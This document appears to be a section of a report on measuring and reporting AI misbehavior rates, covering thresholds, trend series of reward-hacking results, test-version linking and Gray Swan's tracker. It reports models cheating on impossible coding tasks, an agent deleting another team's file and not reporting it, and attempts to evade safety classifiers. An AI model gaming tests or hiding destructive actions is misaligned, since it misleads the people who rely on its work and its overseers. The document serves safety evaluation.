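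By mid-2026, xAI had changed its approach. The framework it adopted on June 30 (xAI, 2026) gives no rate in its section on accepting risk, which refers to risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The test has changed as well. The contents list of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (SpaceXAI is a newer name for xAI) includes a measure called "MASK-Rectified", and xAI corrected its MASK results five days after publication, according to the changelog of its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026). A developer is right to correct a faulty test, but a limit of 1 in 2 on the old version may be stricter or looser on the new one. A threshold therefore has to specify the version of the test and who resets the level when the test changes.

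### Acceptance criteria in the EU Code and in research

xAI's newer wording follows the EU's Code of Practice, whose safety and security chapter the company has signed. The chapter's comparative rule can spare a model an outside evaluation, but the general rule for accepting risk doesn't depend on an earlier model. For each large-scale risk, the developer has to define tiers in terms of what a model can do, and it may add the model's tendencies or estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. The developer must also justify the tiers, leave a safety margin for uncertainty, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable.

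The Code requires several parts of a usable threshold, including the consequence of crossing it, but it lets developers set the levels. Two companies could therefore set very different levels for the same danger. The public may not see them, since developers can publish a summary of their framework and give the full version only to the EU's AI Office. xAI may have numerical tiers it hasn't published.

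Most developers set limits on what a model can do rather than on how often it misbehaves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review, finds that acceptance criteria are usually capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards. It also finds that many organizations rely on marginal risk, the difference in risk from some baseline, but choose different baselines. If one company compared its model with human performance and another with models already on sale, their claims of little added risk would not be comparable.

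*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which directly set how much risk is too much. For example, a risk threshold might allow at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model contributes to an attack that kills 1,000 people. A capability threshold might require that a model be unable to guide a novice through making a dangerous virus.

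The risk threshold is more principled because it concerns the harm itself, but it is much harder to check. Koessler and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base their decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They think regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears much of it.

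The same method works for misbehavior rates. In the imaginary example, the decision to accept at most 100 unstopped failures a year was the risk threshold, and the limit of 1 in 10,000 followed from it. Readers can object that 100 is too many, or recalculate the limit if they doubt that safeguards stop 90% of failures. There is no similar calculation to check for xAI's 1 in 2.

### Levels stated in words

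Anthropic rates misalignment risk in words. It rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", the same rating Bowman, Wagner and colleagues gave in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Fable 5, changing "low" to "very low". Without definitions of the two levels, a reader couldn't have known which was right.

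Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised the rating to "low" in August. According to The Next Web, the change reflected uncertainty. Raising the rating was sensible when the company became less sure, but a single word covers both the size of the risk and the company's confidence in its estimate, so readers can't tell how much either one changed.

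Numerical definitions would separate "very low" risk from "low" risk. If "very low" meant less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and "low" meant less than 1 in 1,000, Anthropic could have written that its best estimate was still below 1 in 10,000 but that it could no longer rule out a higher figure. It could also have said in advance what would change the rating, such as one unauthorized break-in that its monitors missed for a month.

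thezvi has a similar complaint about Anthropic's biology threshold. Teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult projects, and no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model did not cross the threshold, but asks what score would have crossed it. Without an answer, each modest improvement can look like one more step that isn't quite large enough.

People also understand the same words very differently. In 1951, CIA analysts agreed to write that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the work, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. US intelligence agencies now define such phrases as ranges of probability. "Very unlikely", for instance, means 5% to 20%.

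### An estimate on both sides of the line

A numerical threshold can still be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has a capability threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. The threshold therefore has a level and a consequence, but it has proved hard to tell whether Anthropic has crossed it.

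METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic studying the question and published its findings on November 5, 2026. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one. Since October 2025, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives METR's broader estimate of the acceleration in capabilities, which ranged from about 1.3 to 3.

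The Mythos 5.2 system card, published a few days later, has a similar estimate of 1.88, with an interval from 1.62 to 2.28. Mowshowitz notes that 32 of 100 repeated fits of the data gave 2 or more. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). The next day, in a filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

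Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card is about one model and the filing is about where the research is heading. The policy applies when Anthropic either observes or expects the acceleration. Even so, the company's current pace alone could count as above or below the threshold, depending on who has to prove what:

| Rule | Has the pace crossed 2? |
|---|---|
| Crossed if the best estimate is at least 2 | No |
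| Crossed only if the whole interval is above 2 | No |
| Crossed unless the whole interval is below 2 | Yes |

The answers are the same for METR's estimate and the card's. Mowshowitz favors the last rule, since Anthropic can't rule out a pace above 2. That rule is the safest, and it gives a developer a reason to measure more precisely. But if the true pace is 1.6, the developer spends time and money on safeguards early. METR's Ajeya Cotra also read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the report that AI was speeding up the company's research but that it was hard to say exactly how much. He promised an analysis of where the company stood against its policy.

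The answer also depends on what has to double. METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If only AI's contribution counts, the estimate falls from 1.9 to about 1.7. Other measures of acceleration are far higher. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own view, used the growth in merged code to estimate that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers by the second quarter. Some of his colleagues disagree. Anthropic staff who used its best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. A researcher can be far more productive without doubling the pace of progress, because experiments still take time and computing power.

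A developer also needs to say in advance what evidence it will use. In February 2026, Anthropic based its view of this risk partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, citing its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The later work with test scores was much better, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence for METR's conclusions about what caused the speed-up. McCandlish argued that publishing this evidence would help others go faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment.

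Measurements of this kind also arrive late. Anthropic warned investors that it had sometimes identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Its estimates rose from at least 1.5 in the Opus 5.5 card to about 1.9 within six weeks, partly because the later estimates included unreleased models. When a quantity changes that quickly, the developer should set the trigger below the level that matters, so that safeguards are ready in time.

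### Objections to absolute thresholds

Critics can fairly say that any threshold is arbitrary, since little changes between 0.9 and 1.1 failures in 10,000 hours. A February draft of xAI's framework (xAI, 2025) gives them some support, because it listed the limit for a virology test as "X% (e.g. 15%)". The draft also gave the average score of expert virologists, 22.1%, which at least gives the reader some idea of what 15% might mean.

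Aviation regulators have shown that an absolute threshold can involve judgment without being a guess. They require each possible failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur less than about once per billion flight hours, with looser limits for less severe failures. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the rate of accidents from system faults among them. The figure of 100 was a convenient assumption, but engineers can see it and argue about it. The billion-hour limit was based on a comparison with existing aircraft, but it doesn't loosen if the next aircraft is worse.

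A fixed limit that can block a release also gives developers a stronger reason to train for the test than a comparison does. Developers can reduce this problem by using new tasks for every test and having an outside organization keep them secret. They can also check the result against real use after release, and withdraw permissions if the misbehavior rate is too high.

The pressure isn't always harmful. METR tested an earlier version of Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research, which leads Mowshowitz to speculate that Anthropic may have deliberately weakened the model's research ability to keep it under the threshold. If a developer does release a less dangerous model to stay below a limit, the limit has worked, provided the developer doesn't keep using the more dangerous one internally without extra safeguards.

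A threshold such as 1 in 10,000 can suggest more precision than any test can provide, since a modest correlation between runs can change the upper limit of the estimate by a factor of ten. Koessler and her co-authors give the same reason for not relying mainly on risk thresholds yet. But a verbal rating rests on the same weak evidence and doesn't show readers how weak it is. A developer can avoid false precision by setting thresholds in powers of ten and publishing the upper limit beside the estimate, so that readers know when the evidence can't distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

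An acceptable level is hardest to choose for stress tests. Claude Opus 4 hacked 51% of impossible coding tasks when given a plain request, and it isn't obvious whether 30% or 5% would have been good enough. The answer depends on how often programmers give the model impossible tasks. Suppose 1 in 500 real tasks is impossible and the model hacks them as often as in the test. Users would then encounter a hack in about 1 in 1,000 tasks. To bring that down to 1 in 10,000, the developer would have to reduce the rate on the test to 5%.

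The calculation is rough, because models may hack impossible tasks less often in real work than in a test, and it leaves out hacks on tasks that are possible. Still, a developer could estimate the 1 in 500 from its own records and update it as usage changes. A few behaviors don't need the calculation. In OpenAI's honeypot test, the acceptable number of attacks is zero, even though the test is designed to provoke them.

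## What reporting a trend would require

A trend series reports the same measure on the same test for many successive models. The UK AI Security Institute has produced a short one by testing how often models cheat on cybersecurity tasks, with 475 runs per model. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

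If OpenAI had compared each model only with the one before it, it could have reported a 19% reduction for GPT-5.5 and then an 11% increase for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither change looks important when all three rates are shown together. The rates correspond to 67, 54 and 60 bad runs, and chance would often produce that much variation if the three models cheated equally often.

The institute also tested two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos Preview (7.8%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (9.1%), and their rates are again too close to tell apart. Pooling each company's models gives 12.7% for OpenAI and 8.4% for Anthropic, and that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. However, the runs probably include repeats of the same tasks, which would make all of these comparisons less certain.

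### What more models add

A series can also reveal changes that are too small for a comparison of two models to detect. At a misbehavior rate of about 12%, 475 independent runs give the logarithm of the rate a standard error *s* of about 0.12. Suppose we number the models in order of release and fit a straight line to the logarithms. The standard error of the line's slope is:

*s* / √[ Σ(*i* − *ī*)² ]

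Here *i* is a model's position in the series and *ī* is the average position. With two models, the sum is 0.5 and the standard error is about 0.18, so the rate has to fall by about 29% before we can rule out chance. With five models, the sum is 10 and the standard error is about 0.04, so an average fall of about 7% per release is enough. These figures assume the rate changes steadily. Real models also differ from their neighbors for other reasons, which makes the slope less certain.

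People disagree about whether reward hacking is rising or falling, partly because there are so few series like this. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that models increasingly cheat on tests and that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways. System cards often report that hacking has fallen. Both could be right, because a developer can remove the hacks it already tests for while the next model finds new ones. The rate on an old test then falls even if hacking as a whole doesn't. A trend series on a fixed test would also miss new hacks, so it can't replace the search for new kinds of misbehavior.

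### Keeping a series comparable

To report a trend, a developer has to, at a minimum, keep the tasks, instructions, tools, number of attempts and reasoning effort the same for every model.

The developer also has to use the same grader for every model, which is easy to overlook because developers often grade with their own latest model. A stricter grader can make a new model look worse than its predecessor even if the two behave identically. If the developer has kept the transcripts of earlier tests, it can regrade them with the new grader, which takes much less compute than rerunning the old models. It can also plant an opportunity to cheat, such as an answer file that the model has no reason to open, and have a simple program with fixed criteria record whether the model uses it.

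When the tasks change, the developer has to rerun older models on the new version, which it can do only if it still has those models. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of every model it releases for at least as long as the company exists, so it should be able to do this. Outside testers usually can't rerun a model once the developer has withdrawn it.

Each point in the series should be a rate with an uncertainty interval, not a percentage change. The institute's figures nearly meet this requirement, because readers can calculate from the rate and the number of runs that each OpenAI rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

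A developer also has to keep reporting a test when the result gets worse. Developers do publish regressions. The summary of Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 states that the model makes up facts slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, and that in a surprising number of cases it gave a confident answer when it was unsure. But a developer that chooses its tests separately for each card can leave out a bad result without anyone noticing, whereas the omission would leave a visible gap in a series. If the developer has a good reason to retire a test, it can publish the final result and explain why.

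The last requirement is a dated log of corrections, which Anthropic's cards already have. For example, two days after publishing the card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on one test from "max" to "high". A small error like this matters in a series because a later model tested at the wrong effort level wouldn't be comparable. Developers also have to correct every card that reuses the number and any headline percentage based on it, which didn't happen with the 67% in the Claude 4 card.

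A comparison of two models avoids many of these difficulties because the developer can run both in the same week with the same tasks and grader. A practical compromise would be to rerun the last three or four models for each new card. That would cost more than rerunning one, but each card would then contain a short series of rates measured the same way.

### The impossible-task series

Anthropic has published enough results from impossible coding tasks for readers to try building their own series. The 2025 rates below are from the corrected version of Anthropic's Claude 4 card. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview are from *Reward Hacking*, an unofficial summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, and those for Opus 4.7 are from the technology site allthings.how.

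| Model | Plain request | Instruction against hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |
| *Possible break in the series* | | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

There are several signs that the 2025 and 2026 tests differed, so the drop in the middle column from 78% to between 37.5% and 45% may not mean that hacking roughly halved.

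One difference is the number of runs. It was apparently only 40 per model in 2026, but rates of 51% and 19% can't come from 40 runs. This wouldn't matter much by itself, but the smaller number could mean that Anthropic used fewer tasks or different ones.

The results with an instruction against hacking are more suspicious. Opus 4.6 hacked slightly less often than Opus 4 after a plain request, but twice as often as Opus 4 when both were told not to hack. Opus 4.6 may be worse at following the instruction, or Anthropic may have changed the instruction or how it was delivered. In 2025, the instruction was part of the user's request, but allthings.how describes the 2026 version as a system prompt, a set of background instructions the model receives before the conversation starts.

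Even if Anthropic changed nothing, the rates wouldn't establish that Opus 4.6 hacks less than Opus 4 after a plain request. With 40 independent runs, the 95% interval around 45% is about 31% to 60%, which includes 51%. The difference is also no larger than the six-point change in Sonnet 4's rate when Anthropic enlarged its sample in September 2025.

The order of the last two rows is another reason for caution. Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview, so the most recent change is an increase from 37.5% to 45%. Arranging the models by capability, with Mythos Preview last, would make the same rates look like steady progress. The three 2026 rates correspond to 18, 15 and 18 bad runs out of 40, which is consistent with no difference between the models.

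The series also lacks several models that Anthropic released between Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6, including Claude Opus 4.5. Their rates might show when the test changed. The series becomes harder to follow after Opus 4.7. The contents list of the Mythos Preview card has an entry for reward hacking evaluations, but the Opus 5 card's doesn't. Anthropic may have dropped the test or moved the results elsewhere in the card.

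Hacking after a plain request fell by about a third from Sonnet 3.7 to the Claude 4 models. These rates are comparable because Anthropic ran all three models on the same tasks and published the results together. There is no clear evidence of a further fall on these tasks since then. On the impossible tasks with a graphical interface, *Reward Hacking* reports that the rate with a neutral prompt fell from 24.0% for Opus 4.6 to 13.3% for Mythos Preview. So there may well have been some improvement in 2026 that 40 coding runs were too few to detect.

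Anthropic could repair most of the series by running Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4 on the 2026 test.

### Linking two versions of a test

If rerunning every old model is too expensive, a developer can run just one on both versions of a test and use its two scores to link the results. Statisticians do something similar when they replace the basket of goods in a price index. They price the old and new baskets for the same period, then use the ratio to join the two series.

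Suppose a developer has tested three models, A, B and C, and introduced a new version of the test between B and C:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | |
| B | 40% | 50% |
| C | | 30% |

A reader who ignored the change of version would conclude that misbehavior fell by half from A to C. But B's rate is 1.25 times as high on the new version, so the new version evidently provokes more misbehavior. To compare C with A, we multiply the change from B to C on the new version by the change from A to B on the old one:

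*C*/*A* = (30/50) × (40/60) = 0.4

The linked reduction is therefore 60%. The reduction from B to C is 40%, whereas comparing the unlinked rates of 40% and 30% would give only 25%.

A link adds uncertainty because it relies on two extra measurements. With 200 independent runs for each rate in the table, the 95% interval for the reduction from A to C is 45% to 71%. If the developer had rerun A on the new version and found a rate of 75%, the interval would be 50% to 68%. A comparison between two models becomes less reliable as the number of links between them grows.

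The method also assumes that the new version changes every model's rate by the same factor, which can't be exactly true. If A's old rate had been 90%, the link would put its new rate at an impossible 112.5%. Using odds, which are the rate divided by one minus the rate, avoids this problem. B's odds rise from 0.67 to 1, a factor of 1.5. Applying that factor to A's odds gives a new rate of 69%, compared with 75% from the simpler method. Both methods are reasonable, but their estimates differ by six percentage points, and the developer could measure the rate directly instead.

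The assumption can fail much more badly than this. When OpenAI updated its Broken Search Tool test, the ratio of GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate to GPT-6 Astra's went from about 10 to 49. Someone who had used Sol alone to link the two versions would have been wrong about Astra by a factor of about five. Some of that error may be chance, since Astra fails so rarely, but its size is a good reason to link versions with at least two models that behave differently. If the models give similar factors, the link is probably sound; otherwise, the developer should mark a break and start a new series.

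### Why a fixed test wears out

Developers have good reasons to change their tests. When a test stays the same for years, its tasks, or close copies of them, can get into training data by accident, and a developer whose models keep scoring badly will naturally train on similar problems. Later models may also recognize the test more easily. The misbehavior rate then falls faster on the test than it does elsewhere.

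Tests can also saturate, meaning that so many models reach a rate near zero that the test no longer distinguishes between them. Astra made no attacks on OpenAI's honeypots. If its next three successors also make none, the measured rate will stay at zero even if some of them would attack a slightly more tempting target.

A good way to deal with both problems is to keep the tasks secret, replace some of them each year, and report separate rates for the old and new tasks. Suppose the predecessor misbehaves on 20% of both, while the new model misbehaves on 5% of the old tasks and 18% of the new ones. Most of the apparent progress then probably comes from training on the old tasks or similar ones. If the new model's rate is 5% on both, the progress is much more likely to be real. The old tasks also link each year's test to the next.

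This is harder for an outside organization that wants others to be able to check its work. Publishing the tasks lets researchers find mistakes in them, but it also lets developers train on them.

### OpenAI's hubs and Gray Swan's tracker

OpenAI took a step toward trend reporting in May 2025, when it opened a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. The page showed results for several models side by side in four areas: disallowed content, jailbreaks, made-up facts, and whether models prioritize conflicting instructions correctly. OpenAI said it would update the hub periodically, whereas system cards describe a model at launch. It didn't commit to a schedule and warned that it would change its tests as models came close to the maximum score. The four areas didn't include reward hacking or sycophancy.

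OpenAI now publishes its system cards on one site, the Deployment Safety Hub. This makes old results easier to find, but it doesn't make them comparable. For example, the rates for broken tools in the GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra cards come from very different tests.

The most ambitious effort by an outside organization is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan (2026) launched on December 1, 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, 12 of which Gray Swan developed with the chipmaker Nvidia. Their topics include reward hacking, attacks that hide malicious instructions in content, and chemical and biological risks.

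*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the reward-hacking test, in which Gray Swan gives each model 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant of a scenario five times. The model counts as hacking if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent has to free up space in storage that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

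These are some of the results:

| Model | Reward-hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

System cards hardly ever include other developers' rates on the same test. A card for Gemini 3.8 Flash could report a large reduction in hacking from the previous model without telling customers that other companies' models hack far less often. Several developers' rates on one test also give readers some idea of what is achievable, which helps in setting an absolute threshold.

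The tracker's rates are less precise than their decimal places imply. Faisal gives an interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5 but not the number of runs. Five runs of each of the 25 scenarios would make 125, but Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1% doesn't correspond to a whole number of runs out of 125, so some scenarios probably have more than one variant. The interval is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give. With that many runs, GPT-6.2 Astra would have hacked about once and Opus 5.5 about six times, which is too small a difference to rank them with much confidence. The gap between either model and Grok 4.7 is far too large to be due to chance.

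At launch, the tracker is mostly a snapshot, though it contains the start of a trend, since Opus 5.5's rate is 71% lower than Opus 5's. With 140 runs per model, the interval for that reduction would be about 29% to 88%, so Opus 5.5 is probably better, but we don't know by how much. The tracker will become more useful as Gray Swan adds models, if it keeps the scenarios fixed or reruns the old models when it changes them.

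A log of corrections would already be useful for Gray Swan's results. Its announcement lists the five models with the lowest rates, all from OpenAI and Anthropic, at between 0.7% and 9.5%. GPT-6.2 Astra isn't one of them. Two days later, Faisal reported GPT-6.2 Astra in first place with 0.8% and the best Gemini 4 model at 8.0%, which is below the top of Gray Swan's range. Gray Swan may have added models or updated its results in between, and a dated list of changes would show whether it did.

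Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, keeps editorial control and has published a policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra includes its results. Readers may wonder whether a company would publish embarrassing findings about its customers. Nvidia, a Gray Swan partner, did badly in the tests, which is some evidence of independence. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Nvidia's open-weight models were among the worst for reward hacking, and its Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable to hidden instructions, with a failure rate of 94.3% within 15 attacks. Gray Swan has also released the data under a license that allows reuse, so critics can check the results.

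Google did best on that second test, with Gemini 4 Argon following hidden instructions only 2.3% of the time, but the Gemini 4 models hack more than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A single series therefore describes only one behavior, however well the developer maintains it. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top", and companies are more likely to compete on behaviors for which somebody publishes results.

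### A model entry for a system card

A card could report each behavior in a short table with the current level, an interval, the series so far, an estimate for real use and a threshold. Here is what such an entry might look like for Opus 4.7 and impossible coding tasks, using the rates that allthings.how and *Reward Hacking* report:

| Part | Entry | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior | Cheating to pass the tests of an impossible coding task, after a plain request | Version numbers for the tasks and grader |
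| Level | 45% | |
| Interval | About 31% to 60%, if there were 40 independent runs | The actual number of runs and tasks |
| Series, 2025 | Sonnet 3.7: 78%; Opus 4: 51%; Sonnet 4: 51% | A link to the 2026 test |
| Series, 2026 | Opus 4.6: 45%; Mythos Preview: 37.5%; Opus 4.7: 45% | Later models |
| Production estimate | | How many real tasks are impossible, and how often the model hacks them |
| Threshold | | A limit for real use, and what happens if the model exceeds it |

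Anthropic could fill the gaps in the first five rows from its own records and a few hundred extra runs. The production estimate would take more work, but developers have already made similar estimates. OpenAI has used deployment simulation to make them for chats and coding work. Anthropic monitored internal use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or more rarely to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. These behaviors differ from hacking tests, and Anthropic's staff aren't typical customers, but developers could use the same kind of monitoring to look for hacked tests.

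Setting the threshold is more a decision than a measurement. If, as before, 1 task in 500 is impossible and the limit is one hack in 10,000 tasks, Opus 4.7 would hack about 1 task in 1,100, which is nine times the limit. Mythos Preview, which has the lowest rate in the series, would still hack at 7.5 times the limit.
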